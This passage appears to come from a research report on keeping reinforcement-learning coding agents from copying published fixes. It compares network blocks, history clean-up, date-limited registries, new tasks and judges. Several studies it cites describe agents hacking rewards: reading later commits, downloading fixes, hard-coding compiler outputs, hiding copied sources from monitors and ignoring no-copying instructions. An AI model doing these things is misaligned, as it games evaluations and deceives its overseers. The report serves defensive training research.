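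| Services chosen for each task | Any service the trainers leave off the list | Any work that needs a service they forgot | A permitted service may hold a copy of the fix |
| No calls to the task's repository | Direct downloads from the upstream project | Reading the project's own documentation and bug reports there | Copies exist at other addresses |
| Open network, two history commands disabled | The usual ways of reading later commits | Finding out when and why the code changed | The web stays open, and later commits may still be on the disk |

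#### No network

Turning off the network is the only one of the five that closes every online route. Besides cutting off documentation, it breaks some projects' own tests, which contact a live service to upload a file, for example, or to check that a web link works. Offline, those tests time out whatever code the agent writes. Liu and colleagues found nine tasks with such tests among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified and removed them. If trainers left tasks like these in a training set, every attempt at them would score zero, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

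Verma's agent worked offline on about 280 SWE-bench tasks. Verma calls the sealed network "necessary but not sufficient" and recommends filtering commands as well, because the agent also tried commands that could have broken its environment or interfered with the tests. The runs don't show what the agent lost by working offline. The model had 14 billion parameters, and only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, which Verma attributes mainly to the scarcity of rewards and the difficulty of the tasks for a model that size.

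Closing the network also doesn't remove commits already on the disk. Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model without removing them. At step 10, about 5% of its attempts used a command that reached past the base commit, and by step 200, 99% did. Using these commands raised the average reward by 0.30, where a pass earns 1. The increase in their use is strong evidence that training can teach agents to look for answers.

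#### Package installation only

Liu and colleagues describe a policy that blocks outgoing traffic except to the training system and a package proxy, a server that fetches software for the agent. They tested the policy, together with the removal of later commits from the repository history, on 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Qwen3.8-27B. Without either restriction, the model passed 39 and used a leaked answer in 19 of those, mostly from the history. With both, it passed 30, and the audit found no copying. The sample is small, and the team applied both restrictions together, so the result doesn't show how much each one mattered.

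The agents may have had even less access than this suggests. According to the team's evaluation settings, the network is blocked while the agent works, and a dependency proxy is available only for grading SWE-bench Pro.

An agent can change settings inside its own sandbox, so Liu and colleagues enforce their access rules in the network outside it. Each sandbox also checks at start-up that it cannot reach the cloud provider's internal services, and the attempt fails if any responds. Cursor describes its registry proxy only as a "best-effort control".

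#### Services chosen for each task

DeepSeek's DSec platform runs about 3 million sandboxes a day in a single production unit. In one example from Huang and colleagues, an agent working on a task from Sphinx, a Python documentation tool, can reach PyPI but not npm. Trainers can also change the permissions between stages, so a set-up script can download things that the agent cannot.

A per-task list of permitted services doesn't prevent copying if one of those services provides an existing solution. DeepSeek's agents had looked for existing implementations by searching for reachable mirrors, going through services that distribute Go packages, and installing newer releases. DSec filters traffic by network address, port and protocol, so it can allow or deny a whole service but not a single package within it. Huang and colleagues say these controls address only part of the problem, and their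 experiments measure the platform's speed and memory use, not how much copying the controls prevent.

#### No calls to the task's repository

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a blocker that refuses network commands mentioning the task's repository but leaves documentation and packages open. It restricts ordinary research less than tighter rules do, but it still blocks some legitimate reading, since many projects keep their manuals, release notes and bug reports in the same place as their code. It also checks the address in the command, not what the agent receives, so the agent could still get the same fix from a package registry or a mirror. Even so, the Qwen team judged that the rule effectively eliminated copying in that run.

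#### Open network, some history commands disabled

Song and colleagues disabled the two history commands to stop agents from finding the fix. But this does not delete the commits, and version-control systems offer other ways to read them. One of the collections the team used was SWE-Gym. General Reasoning, a company that later trained its own model on SWE-Gym, found the upstream fix in that collection's history.

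This looks like the worst trade-off of the five. An agent can no longer easily find out why a line of code exists, which a maintainer would want to know, but the published fix is still on the web.

### How much history should an agent keep?

Trainers who remove later commits can keep everything up to the base commit, as Liu and colleagues do, or replace the whole history with a single commit, as Cursor does. A single commit is simpler and safer, because keeping the earlier history means finding and deleting everything that leads to a later commit, including branches, tags and links to the original online repository.

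That clean-up can fail without anyone noticing. Liu and colleagues let an attempt continue if a clean-up step fails, so that a slow deletion doesn't ruin the attempt. On one run, they discovered after 240 training steps that the clean-up was missing. They now confirm directly that no branches, tags or online links remain.

If a repository's history were reduced to a single commit, an engineer could no longer see who changed a line and why, or search for the change that introduced a bug. They would also lose examples of how the project fixed similar problems. Some projects calculate their version number from tags in the history, and their builds can break without those tags.

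Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HAFixAgent*, measured how much commit history helps an agent repair bugs. They looked for the last commit that had changed the faulty lines in 854 Java bugs and 501 Python bugs, and found one for 71% of the Java bugs and 87% of the Python bugs. The other fixes only added new lines, which have no earlier version to look up.

The team then told an agent where each bug was and gave it information from those commits. With the strongest of three models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the best way of choosing that information increased the number of repairs by 4.4% on the Java bugs and 1.1% on the Python bugs. Weaker models gained up to 64.3%.

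Combining three ways of choosing the historical information repaired 684 Java bugs, compared with 522 without history. But the combined figure counts a bug as repaired if any one of three attempts succeeded, and three attempts would repair more bugs than one even without history.

A strong model probably loses little on most individual bugs when trainers collapse a repository's history into one commit. The study is weaker evidence about training, because the agent received the relevant information without finding it itself. An agent that trains on single-commit repositories gets no practice at working out which old change matters.

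Encouraging agents to inspect the commit history is risky if later commits are still there. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that cleaning the SWE-bench Pro images lowered Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points. In a separate test, the prompt told agents to inspect the history, which is good advice for an engineer. With that prompt, Qwen3.6 27B scored 17% higher on the images with the leak than on the cleaned ones, and Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 21% higher.

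Keeping history up to the base commit is the better choice for trainers who can verify that everything later has been removed. An older commit will sometimes contain the answer to a regression, but a maintainer fixing the bug at the time could have read it too.

### When the package registry has the fix

An allow-list of registries lets an agent install what a project needs, but it also lets the agent download a repaired version of the package it is supposed to repair. Go packages are a particular problem. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes how General Reasoning trained a model to work in teams of agents, partly on coding tasks. It reports that the public service for Go packages can supply any later commit of a task's repository as if it were a release. Copies of the project under other owners' names have the same version labels.

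Trainers can limit access to a package registry by name or by date. Zarov and colleagues limit it by name, blocking requests for the task's own project and its copies while allowing other Go packages. The rest of the registry stays current, but someone has to list every name under which the project's code appears.

A date limit doesn't require such a list. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), a benchmark about adapting old code to newer packages, places a proxy between PyPI and the package installer. The proxy hides every release after a chosen date, and the installer picks from the remaining versions as usual. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that agents find with those that maintainers fix, applies its limit when it builds the environment, replacing any package version released after the cutoff with the last one released before it.

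#### What a date limit preserves and distorts

A date-limited registry still lets an agent practise choosing compatible versions and recovering from failed installs. It also suits old code, which may not run with today's packages. If trainers set the cutoff to the date of the base commit, no release in the registry can contain a fix that developers merged later.

*PROBE*'s reconstruction skips releases that their developers have since withdrawn, so its environments can differ from what a developer would have installed on that day. The date limit causes a bigger distortion, because the agent may never see a current package. This matters most in security work, where the right repair is often to install a newer release. According to *VulnBump*, 94% of the vulnerability findings in one security company's data have a known fixed version. If the date limit is earlier than that version's release,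 the agent cannot make the correct repair.

Choosing a safe release also takes skill. In one arm of *VulnBump*, Claude Code had web search but no security scanner. It failed 20 upgrades that a simple script could do, and in 15 of them it chose a version that was still vulnerable. An agent that trains without registries would get no practice at choosing safe releases.

Some companies may want the opposite of a date limit when they use agents. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that makes coding agents use the latest releases. For example, it blocks a request for numpy 1.26.4 when 2.5.4 is available. An agent trained on fixed lists of old versions might learn that old versions are normal. A date-limited registry should do less harm, because the agent can still ask for the newest release. In training it gets the newest release as of the date limit, and in real use the same request gets a current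 one.

#### Frozen copies of the web

Trainers could limit the web in a similar way, by saving pages from before the fix and letting agents search only those. Agents could still practise comparing sources and checking which version a page describes. Search results would also stay the same from day to day.

But agents would search a much smaller web than real engineers use, and they might learn to give up when a page is missing. Selecting pages by date is also unreliable. An old bug report may link to the fix if someone saved the page after the developers closed the report, as with the Django ticket that one of Xiaomi's agents read. Trainers would need copies saved before the fix, and many pages have none.

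Freezing the registry and the web doesn't change what the model remembers. In a cricket-betting environment that Zarov and colleagues based on real matches, agents won 61.8% of their bets, compared with 57.5% expected from the market's odds, possibly because the model remembered some of the results. In an insurance simulator, the team altered historical storms so that agents couldn't recognise the year. Changing a bug in a similar way would mean writing a new task.

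### What happened when one team closed the routes

Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1 in 147 environments and audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They searched for commands that read past the base commit, downloads from code-hosting sites and other warning signs, and confirmed each finding in the raw logs. By the end of the run they had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

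Most of that work addressed problems other than access. Sixty environments revealed some of the answer themselves. For example, SWE-rebench V2, a collection of coding tasks, listed every hidden test by name whenever an agent submitted a failing solution. Another 49 had crashes or other failures that ended sessions early. Only 14 were classified as letting agents recover answers from places such as the repository's history, the upstream project or a registry. The total of 305 mostly reflects how unreliable training environments are in general.

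Still, those 14 environments show why partial restrictions are difficult. OpenSWE, another collection of coding tasks, came with the project's full history, including the fixes. After the team removed the later commits, 24 of 66 audited sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others, and so account for about 87% of the total reward. Training on all 66 sessions would mostly have reinforced downloading.

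In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from network downloads. The team concluded that closing one route often led agents to hack through another. The figures don't include how many sessions used GitHub before the history clean-up, so they can't show how many agents switched.

#### Rules for each request

The team couldn't always turn off the network, because setting up some tasks involved copying repositories and installing packages. It built a proxy outside the sandbox that checks the site, page address and type of each request. The proxy applies stricter rules after set-up, before the agent runs its first command. In machine-learning tasks, for example, agents can install packages and download models, but can't download datasets from Hugging Face, a site that hosts both models and datasets.

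The proxy is more precise than DSec's filter because it can allow a registry but refuse one project within it. It also refuses forbidden requests immediately and gives the reason, so agents don't waste time waiting. Before enforcing a rule, the team can run it in a mode that only records what it would have blocked.

Testing rules in advance is useful because strict rules also stop honest work. Zarov and colleagues had to repair 23 environments for problems such as blocking legitimate builds and hiding results from agents. They conclude that "network access is a policy, not a switch", but they still turned the network off wherever they could.

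#### Why closing most routes may not be enough

A partly restricted environment can still reward agents for looking up solutions. Suppose, for illustration, that a fix remains in five places, and an agent has a 60% chance of finding it in each place it searches, independently of the others.

| Routes still open | Chance that an agent which tries them all finds the fix |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99% |
| 3 | 94% |
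| 2 | 84% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0 | 0% |

Closing three of the five routes lowers the agent's chance of finding an existing solution only from 99% to 84%, and by then the agent may have lost its documentation and history. Most of the benefit comes from closing the last two routes, which are probably the hardest for trainers to notice.

Real agents don't try every route, and some give up when the easy ones are blocked. In the OpenSWE audit, 42 of the 66 sessions didn't download the fix. But if persistent agents earn far more reward, training will make persistence more common, as it did for the model whose use of later commits rose to 99%. A restriction that looks adequate at the start of training may fail later, so trainers need to read trajectories throughout the run.

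Turning off the network does little harm when a task needs nothing from outside. Trainers can reserve request-by-request rules and frequent audits for tasks where outside information matters. DeepSeek and General Reasoning built their own systems for this, which a small team may not have the resources to do. Such a team could keep the repository history up to the base commit, limit the package registry by date and block everything else. It could also store documentation for the installed packages on disk, so that agents can still look things up without live web search.

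## Can tasks be built that have no published answer?

Network blocks, proxies and date limits keep an agent from reaching a published fix. If nobody has written a fix, the agent can read documentation, search the project's history and install packages as a developer would. Looking for a fix only wastes steps, while reading documentation can help the agent pass, so an ordinary pass-or-fail reward would encourage research and discourage searching for answers.

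Trainers can get tasks with no published answer by paying engineers to write new ones, by using private code, or by inserting bugs into working code. Each method still leaves an answer in some of the places where ordinary fixes can be found.

| Where an answer could survive | New task for a public project | Past fix from a company's private code | Bug inserted into a public project |
|---|---|---|---|
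| The repository's history | Only if the project later merges something similar | Yes, until someone removes the later commits | Yes, because earlier commits contain the working code |
| The public web | Once the makers publish the task | Unlikely | Yes, in the project's public source |
| Package registries | Only if a later release adds something similar | Unlikely | Yes, in any release with the working code |
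| Leftover copies on the machine | If the container also holds the reference solution | Possible | Yes, if the same package is installed separately |
| The model's memory | Once the task enters training data | Unlikely | Often, since the model may have trained on the original code |

### Newly written tasks

In May 2026 the data company Datacurve released DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks from 91 public repositories in five programming languages. In *DeepSWE*, a conference talk on the benchmark's design, Shi (2026) explains that many of the task writers maintain or contribute to the projects they write tasks for, so they know what kind of change a project might accept. But they never submit their solutions to the projects. Compared with SWE-bench Pro, the prompts are about half as long, averaging 2,158 characters, and the reference solutions are about five times as long, averaging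 668 lines. The hidden tests check what the program does, so an agent can pass with a different design from the task writer's.

Shi also reported that Opus 4.6 tried to recover the reference fix from a project's history in 25% of runs, and Opus 4.7 in 18%. These figures count attempts and combine Datacurve's own trials with runs on SWE-bench Pro. They don't show that DeepSWE's solutions leaked, because nobody had merged those solutions into the projects.

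In the first version of DeepSWE, agents could see commits made after the base commit, so they might have found a similar change if a project's developers had happened to merge one. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Datacurve's post about its June revision, reports that the company searched the upstream projects and found no similar change as of 5 June, but deleted the later history anyway. Datacurve also moved grading to a separate container.

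The scores support Datacurve's account. Of the ten configurations it ran on both versions, six scored higher on the new one and four scored lower, none by more than 3.8 points. If agents had been using the later history, most scores should have dropped, as they did when others cleaned the SWE-bench Pro images. But the revision also fixed changes in dependencies and removed unreliable tests, which could have hidden a small drop.

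Outsiders have checked little of this. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) checked whether one task was original and found no trace of the requested function in the project's code, pull requests or issues. Kim also ran all 113 reference solutions against their own tests, and four failed, even when rerun alone. Faulty tasks, unreliable tests or changes in the environment might explain the failures, and the June revision may have fixed some of them.

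*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that used more checks. Engineers in the talent network Toptal wrote its 100 tasks. They could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public, but they could start from an old issue that nobody had solved. The research team compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates. It also monitors the upstream projects for changes that overlap with its reference solutions. A project might eventually carry out a realistic request, so a task can acquire a published answer at any time.

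#### Why these benchmarks still run offline

Neither benchmark gives agents the internet access that new tasks should allow. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's agents work offline. Vrdoljak and colleagues also keep their agents offline, seal later commits, and install the necessary packages in advance.

Evaluators now have a good reason to run Datacurve's *DeepSWE* offline, because its answers are public. Anyone who downloads the benchmark gets a folder with the reference solution to each task. The benchmark hides that folder from the agent during a run, but an agent with internet access could download its own copy.

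Giving agents network access might not teach them much anyway. Vrdoljak and colleagues tell task writers that a task's difficulty must not come from facts missing from the repository. This is a fair rule for an offline test, but outside research helps little with the tasks it produces. To teach research, trainers would need new tasks that require outside documentation, like those in *BeyondSWE*, but with no merged fix.

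The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. *RealSWE* (2026), a study of how agents handle realistic user requests, found only 19 candidates among DeepSWE's 113 tasks, all of them requests for new features. Shi acknowledges that DeepSWE has too few tasks that involve finding bugs or restructuring existing code. Inventing a feature nobody has built is probably easier than finding a real bug nobody has fixed.

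### Private code

Cursor's strict harness is meant only for tests built from old bugs in public projects. Jain says this is one reason the company prefers tests built from non-public repositories, such as its own CursorBench. In those tests, agents can use their tools as they would in real work, because no outside site has the fix.

Even if a task's answer is unpublished, the company that built the task may still have it. Superconductor, which makes a shared workspace for teams and their coding agents, built a benchmark from ten of its own merged pull requests. It gave agents a specification inferred from each pull request and withheld the original code. Rajendhran writes in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* that a routine audit found a solution by Composer 2.5 that looked too much like the original. The agent's log showed that it had searched the company's pull requests,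 found the merged commit and copied it.

The company then audited 339 runs by 38 combinations of model and harness. In 49 of them, the agent had retrieved the original solution. It reused the solution directly in 32 of those runs, and in the other 17 it read the solution and relied on it while writing its own. In 12 of the 49, the agent had searched GitHub or used its command-line tool, while in others it found the solution in the local history or by fetching branches. Grok 4.5 retrieved the solution in 20 of its 30 runs.

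Superconductor removed everything after the base commit and the link to the online repository, and blocked GitHub. It kept the earlier history and left the rest of the network accessible. When it reran the benchmark, it found no sign of any later commit in the logs, and only two agents tried to fetch more history. Grok 4.5 in Cursor's harness, at its highest reasoning setting, fell from first place to eighth.

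Keeping code private makes fixes much easier to hide, although an agent working inside the company's own repository could still find them there. A fix to a public project may survive on mirrors and in registries the trainer doesn't know about, while a company usually knows where its own code is. Superconductor's agents could still use general documentation and download packages, and mainly lost access to GitHub, including other projects' bug reports. However, the company tested finished models, and an agent that trains for long enough might find a route the company missed.

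### Bugs inserted into working code

Inserting bugs takes the fewest resources of the three methods. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that trainers can create many tasks from one working environment, which takes the most resources to build.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes how the Qwen team built about 800,000 such tasks in more than nine programming languages. The team started with public projects that already ran in containers and changed their code, sometimes with a model and sometimes by fixed rules. It kept a change only if it made existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass again. The team then generated a bug report and removed the tests that exposed the bug.

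No developer has published a fix for an inserted bug, but the project's original code is the fix, and it can easily leak. Zarov and colleagues found that the environment in *SWE-smith* (2025), an earlier collection that the Qwen team built on, left the inserted bug as an uncommitted change. An agent could therefore use version control to see the bug or restore the original file.

Saving the bug as a commit solves only part of the problem, because the previous commit contains the working code. Trainers would therefore have to collapse the whole history into a single commit, which most real bugs don't require.

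An agent with network access could also download a published release of the package and compare it with the broken copy. This makes the fix for an inserted bug in a popular project easier to look up than the fix for a real one, which appears only in later versions. Inserting bugs would work better with private or newly written code.

Some trainers make the bugs more realistic by taking them from the project's past. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) instructs a model to search a repository's history for old bug fixes, undo them, and make small repairs so that the program still runs. Developers really made these bugs, but the history also contains the fixes.

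#### Do artificial bugs teach what real ones do?

Developers usually learn of a real bug because a user noticed something wrong, while an inserted bug starts as an edit that broke a test. According to the survey, inserted bugs therefore resemble real issues less, and recent work mixes real and inserted bugs.

Researchers have tried several ways to narrow the gap. The system in *SWE-Hub* (2026) puts bugs in code that other parts of the program depend on, so the failure shows up away from its cause. A separate agent then writes the report as a user might, describing the symptoms but not the cause. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a method that learns from real fixes to generate new tasks.

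For *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and Lee (2025) asked agents to add features to existing projects and kept the cases where an agent accidentally broke some tests. Models trained on 1,200 of these accidental bugs did 2% better than models trained on 3,000 bugs from other collections. This suggests that how a bug arises affects what a model learns from it. But the margin is small, and the collections may also have differed in difficulty or variety. The models learned by imitating recorded solutions, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning.

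The Qwen team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on a stronger model's successful attempts at artificial tasks. It tried to use as little synthetic data as it could at that stage, because too much might make Qwen3-Coder-Next overspecialised. For reinforcement learning, the team says it drew its tasks from real software engineering work. This was a guiding principle, and the team doesn't report an experiment that directly compares real and inserted bugs.

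Agents probably learn little about research from fixing inserted bugs, even with the network open. The project worked with its installed packages before someone inserted the bug, so an agent can often repair it from the surrounding code.

### Cost, secrecy and realism

Writing new tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Thirty-nine engineers contributed to *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, and 17 of them wrote the final 100 tasks. Each author had to get a draft approved, then build the environment, write a solution and a grader, and run a frontier model on the task five times. A senior engineer checked the result. Meta and Poolside, by contrast, each gathered more than 10,000 tasks, largely from existing project histories.

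Tasks that are hard enough to separate the best models may also be too hard to train weaker ones. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four of the seven models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. A pass-or-fail reward would give those models very few successes to learn from. Vrdoljak and colleagues award partial credit, under which the same models scored between 32% and 40%. Training on partial credit would give them much more feedback.

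A new task also loses its main advantage once its solution is public. Vrdoljak and colleagues released 24 tasks and kept 76 private because they expect the public ones to end up in training data. This problem matters less for training than for benchmarks, because a company doesn't need to publish its training tasks.

Small changes to a public task may not stop agents from reusing known answers. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, agents had to write a C compiler, but one agent stored the correct outputs for the known test programs instead. The team renamed the variables and changed the spacing in the programs, but the stored answers still matched all 518 of them. When the team changed the structure of the code, almost all of the stored answers stopped matching, but it considers newly generated programs the only complete fix.

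Keeping tasks secret makes results hard to check. Outsiders can't examine the tasks in CursorBench, and Cursor makes one of the models that companies would want to compare. Vrdoljak and colleagues released some of their tasks, so others can inspect the method, but 76 tasks remain private.

Even a perfect supply of unsolved tasks would leave out part of an engineer's job, which is finding and using fixes that others have written. An agent trained only on such tasks would learn that looking for an existing fix wastes time, and it might write its own patch for a bug that a library's maintainers had fixed months earlier. Trainers could mix in backports and dependency upgrades so that the agent also practices judging when to use an existing fix.

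## Can instructions and grading separate research from copying?

A trainer can leave documentation, history and packages within the agent's reach, say which uses are allowed, and withhold the reward when the agent breaks the rules. Research would still help the agent pass, but copying would not be rewarded. The Qwen team's penalty for lookup cut attempts from 38% of runs to 1%, so a reward rule can change behaviour a lot. The hard part is building a grader that can tell research from copying. Current graders miss a good deal of copying and sometimes flag honest work.

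### Xiaomi's safeguards for MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models in October 2026. To limit copying, it combined special training examples, instructions, a search for leaks and a grader. But it also kept the coding containers off the network, so its agents couldn't read online documentation. The run shows what instructions and grading can add when containers are sealed, but it is weak evidence on whether they could replace sealing.

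#### Examples that correct a shortcut

In early experiments, MiMo tended to hack its rewards. Xiaomi turned these cases into training examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, rewrites the step where it went wrong, and continues from the task description. The rewritten step keeps the original mistake recognisable and makes the correction explicit. For example, an agent that had planned to read the fix in a newer release might note that this would bypass the repair, then return to the code it was given.

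Xiaomi added the examples in mid-training, before reinforcement learning. If the model then rarely looks for the fix, reinforcement learning has fewer copied fixes to reward. Xiaomi reports that the examples improved the model's alignment but gives no figures.

#### Instructions and a search for leaks

Xiaomi instructed agents not to retrieve existing solutions or bypass the required implementation. It also removed later commits, build logs and leftover patches, but kept the third-party packages that agents needed to rebuild a project offline.

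A "hack agent" then tried to cheat in the prepared environments. It checked known routes, such as cached files and preinstalled copies of the target project, and searched for new ones. It found many that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training and had missed in its clean-up. Xiaomi kept repairing the environments and rerunning the agent until it could no longer find an exploit in any of them.

This test catches only the leaks that the agent running it can find. Zarov and colleagues audited 2,698 MiMo coding tasks and found the finished implementation still on the main branch in 519 of them, about a fifth. If those were among the tasks Xiaomi screened, its hack agent missed a common leak.

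#### Setting the reward to zero

During training, Xiaomi's agents made a group of 16 attempts at each task. For most coding tasks, a grading model read the group's attempts together, along with the submitted code and test results. If the evidence confirmed that an attempt depended on an external or leaked answer, the grader set its reward to zero. The training system then calculated each attempt's advantage, which in *MiMo-V2.6* is its reward minus the group average.

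Suppose a group has four attempts, and two of them pass:

| Attempt | Tests | Reward and advantage without the correction | Reward and advantage with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derives the fix | Pass | 1, +0.50 | 1, +0.75 |
| Copies the fix | Pass | 1, +0.50 | 0, −0.25 |
| Gets the code wrong | Fail | 0, −0.50 | 0, −0.25 |
| Gets the code wrong | Fail | 0, −0.50 | 0, −0.25 |

The correction lowers the group's average from 0.5 to 0.25, so the honest pass's credit rises from +0.50 to +0.75 and training discourages the copy. If the system had kept the old average, the honest pass would have stayed at +0.50.

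The grader also ranks the passing solutions by quality and shifts credit towards the better ones. In this example, only one passing solution is left, so the ranking doesn't change its credit.

The correction is weaker on hard tasks, where looking up the fix helps an agent most. If the copy had been the only passing attempt, all four rewards and advantages would have become zero, so training would have neither rewarded nor discouraged the copy.

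The correction can also miss some copies. If the grader's output is unusable, the system keeps the original advantages, so a copied fix keeps its credit. Xiaomi describes the correction only for groups with both passes and failures. For some tasks that agents usually pass, it instead multiplies the test reward by scores for the quality of the code and the agent's behaviour.

This reading is expensive. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger model, and grading of all kinds took 12.7% of that, or about $330,000.

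#### What "under 2%" counts

Xiaomi logged fewer than 2% of attempts as confirmed hacks throughout the training of both models. That rate counts only hacks that the grader detected and could confirm, and an agent that writes the fix from memory leaves no download or opened file as evidence. Xiaomi also audited trajectories offline for shortcuts that its hack agent hadn't found before training, but it doesn't report a separate rate for them.

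The true share could be several times higher. When NVIDIA's prompt required original work, its judges found 10 copied solutions in a sample where human readers found 33. A grader that missed the same proportion would report 2% when the true figure was between 6% and 7%. Xiaomi's agents had fewer ways to find the fix, so its grader may have had fewer copied solutions to miss. But the low rate can't be attributed to the grader alone, because the closed network and cleaned environments also limited copying.

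### Judges that look at different evidence

Other teams use judges too, but they differ in what the judge examines and whether its verdict affects training.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge used in training Beam, an open-weight model. When a submission passed its tests, the judge examined the submitted code and the program that ran the tests. If it found a successful hack, the submission got no reward. Checking only passing submissions saves computing power, since failed ones get no reward regardless.

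This judge is well suited to catching code written to game the tests, such as a program with the expected answers written into it. But a copied fix looks like ordinary good code, so a judge given only the code and the tests has little basis for detecting it. Reflection therefore relied mainly on removing later commits and other traces of the solution to prevent copying.

*One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) describes a check that can catch such copies. The team scans each complete trajectory for searches aimed at the target repository, downloads of its code or patches, and access to the exact commit that fixed the bug. An attempt with confirmed retrieval scores zero. The team describes this penalty mainly as a rule for evaluation, although it presents the whole protocol as protecting training too.

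A copied run also stays in the final average as a zero. Suppose an agent attempts 100 fixes, deriving 60, copying 20 and failing on 20. Its score is 60% if the evaluator counts the copied runs as failures, but 75% if the evaluator discards them. Discarding them would reward an agent for copying on the tasks it finds hardest.

Poolside built its judge to detect known strategies, namely reading leaked history and searching the web for reference solutions. It ran the judge on finished evaluations of Laguna M.1 and XS.2 and added manual review. In training, fixed automatic checks set the rewards, so the judge had no effect on what the models learned. A judge built to detect known strategies can easily miss a new one. For its later model, Laguna S 2.1, Poolside worked on adversarial judging to detect more hacking. It also published every trajectory from the final evaluations so outsiders can look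 for hacking the judge missed.

### When the judge punishes research

An overly strict grader could teach agents to avoid documentation. In the example with four attempts, suppose the agent that derived the fix had read a library's manual, and the grader mistook this for copying while missing the real copy. The honest attempt would get −0.25 and the copy +0.75. If the grader often made this mistake, the agent would lose the research skills that an open environment is supposed to preserve.

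*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) includes a good rule in its judge's instructions for a benchmark whose solutions are public: "Judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." An agent that obtains the reference solution fails, even if it rewrites the code or also does real work. A blocked request or a missing page doesn't count as obtaining an answer, so the judge goes on to check how the agent solved the task.

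Under this rule, an agent could read a project's manual on the same site that hosts the fix. A judge that flagged any visit to the upstream repository would penalise the agent for this. But the rule also doesn't penalise failed attempts to get the fix, so an agent could keep trying new routes until one worked. Trainers would need to track failed attempts, even if they didn't penalise them.

Even a careful reader can't always tell whether an action is research or copying. In one of Xiaomi's cases, an agent repairing Sphinx listed the available releases because it thought a later version had probably fixed the bug. Xiaomi classes this as a step towards copying, but an engineer checking compatibility would run the same query. Xiaomi's grader partly avoids this problem because it sets the reward to zero only when the evidence confirms that the solution depended on the answer.

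*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents coding problems where they could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the tests. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous hacks. Deciding whether a web page helped an agent too much is harder. NVIDIA's judges agreed with human readers less often about whether an exploit had helped than about whether the agent had attempted one.

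A general definition of reward hacking may also fail to cover looking up a solution. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a judge to score responses for reward hacking from 0 to 10, defined as exploiting a flaw in the evaluation instead of answering correctly. A copied fix is usually correct, so it might get a low score. Trainers who want to stop copying need a rule about where the solution came from.

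Trainers also need to test the judge on tasks they didn't use to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. Any judge tuned on a small sample could have the same problem, though this one wasn't used to detect copied fixes.

### When the agent hides its sources

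Punishing only the copying that a grader can see increases the reward for hidden copying. Suppose both passing attempts in a group of four copied the fix, one openly and one without leaving evidence. Without a grader, each gets an advantage of +0.50. If the grader catches only the open copy, that attempt's advantage falls to −0.25 and the hidden one's rises to +0.75. Over many rounds, training could favour agents that copy in ways the grader can't detect.

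An agent can't easily hide a download, because the harness records every command and its result. It can much more easily leave something out of its written reasoning. It could open a file without explaining why, or write the fix from memory without mentioning that it remembers it. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, cites a warning from 2025 research that monitoring a model's reasoning could lead it to obscure what it is doing, and a finding that models use information they never mention in their visible reasoning.

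A safer design would base penalties only on recorded commands and results, not on the reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for audits. But this would not catch copying from memory.

Something similar can happen without rule-breaking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimiser that revised an agent's prompt using a judge's scores. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the optimiser made the agent wrap every explanation in standard phrases that contained them. The scores rose, but the added text was meaningless. An agent rewarded for sounding original might learn to describe a copied fix as its own reasoning.

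### When the agent ignores the instruction

Instructions are easy to add, leave every resource open, and can have a large effect. During the development of Laguna S 2.1, Poolside's judge at one point flagged more than half of the trajectories on SWE-bench tasks because the model had found the original pull request online and used it. The Decoder's *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model* reports that a small change to the prompt brought the rate below 2%. Air Street Press' *Poolside’s Laguna S 2.1* explains that the change was an instruction not to use solutions found online, and that Poolside had calibrated the judge on trajectories labelled by people.

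SWE-bench is a benchmark, so these runs were probably tests of a model still in training. It is unclear whether Poolside also added the instruction to its training tasks. The low rate includes only flagged runs, and NVIDIA's judges missed the most copying after a similar instruction.

A model may also stop following an instruction if the reward doesn't depend on it. Poolside found that reinforcement learning tends to make models forget how to follow constraints in their system prompt, unless earlier training covers this explicitly. Without that training, models got zero reward on more than half of Poolside's agentic tasks because they broke a constraint before any of their code counted. To fix this, Poolside trained on examples in which agents solved the coding task and also obeyed extra rules. Xiaomi had a related reason for not training in commercial harnesses. Their long prompts contain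 many requirements that the reward doesn't measure, and Xiaomi expected the model to ignore them.

Forbidding an agent to copy and then rewarding it for copying might even be harmful, because the agent could learn that it can ignore its developers. This concern is based on MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that permission to hack prevented most of the wider misbehaviour in their model.

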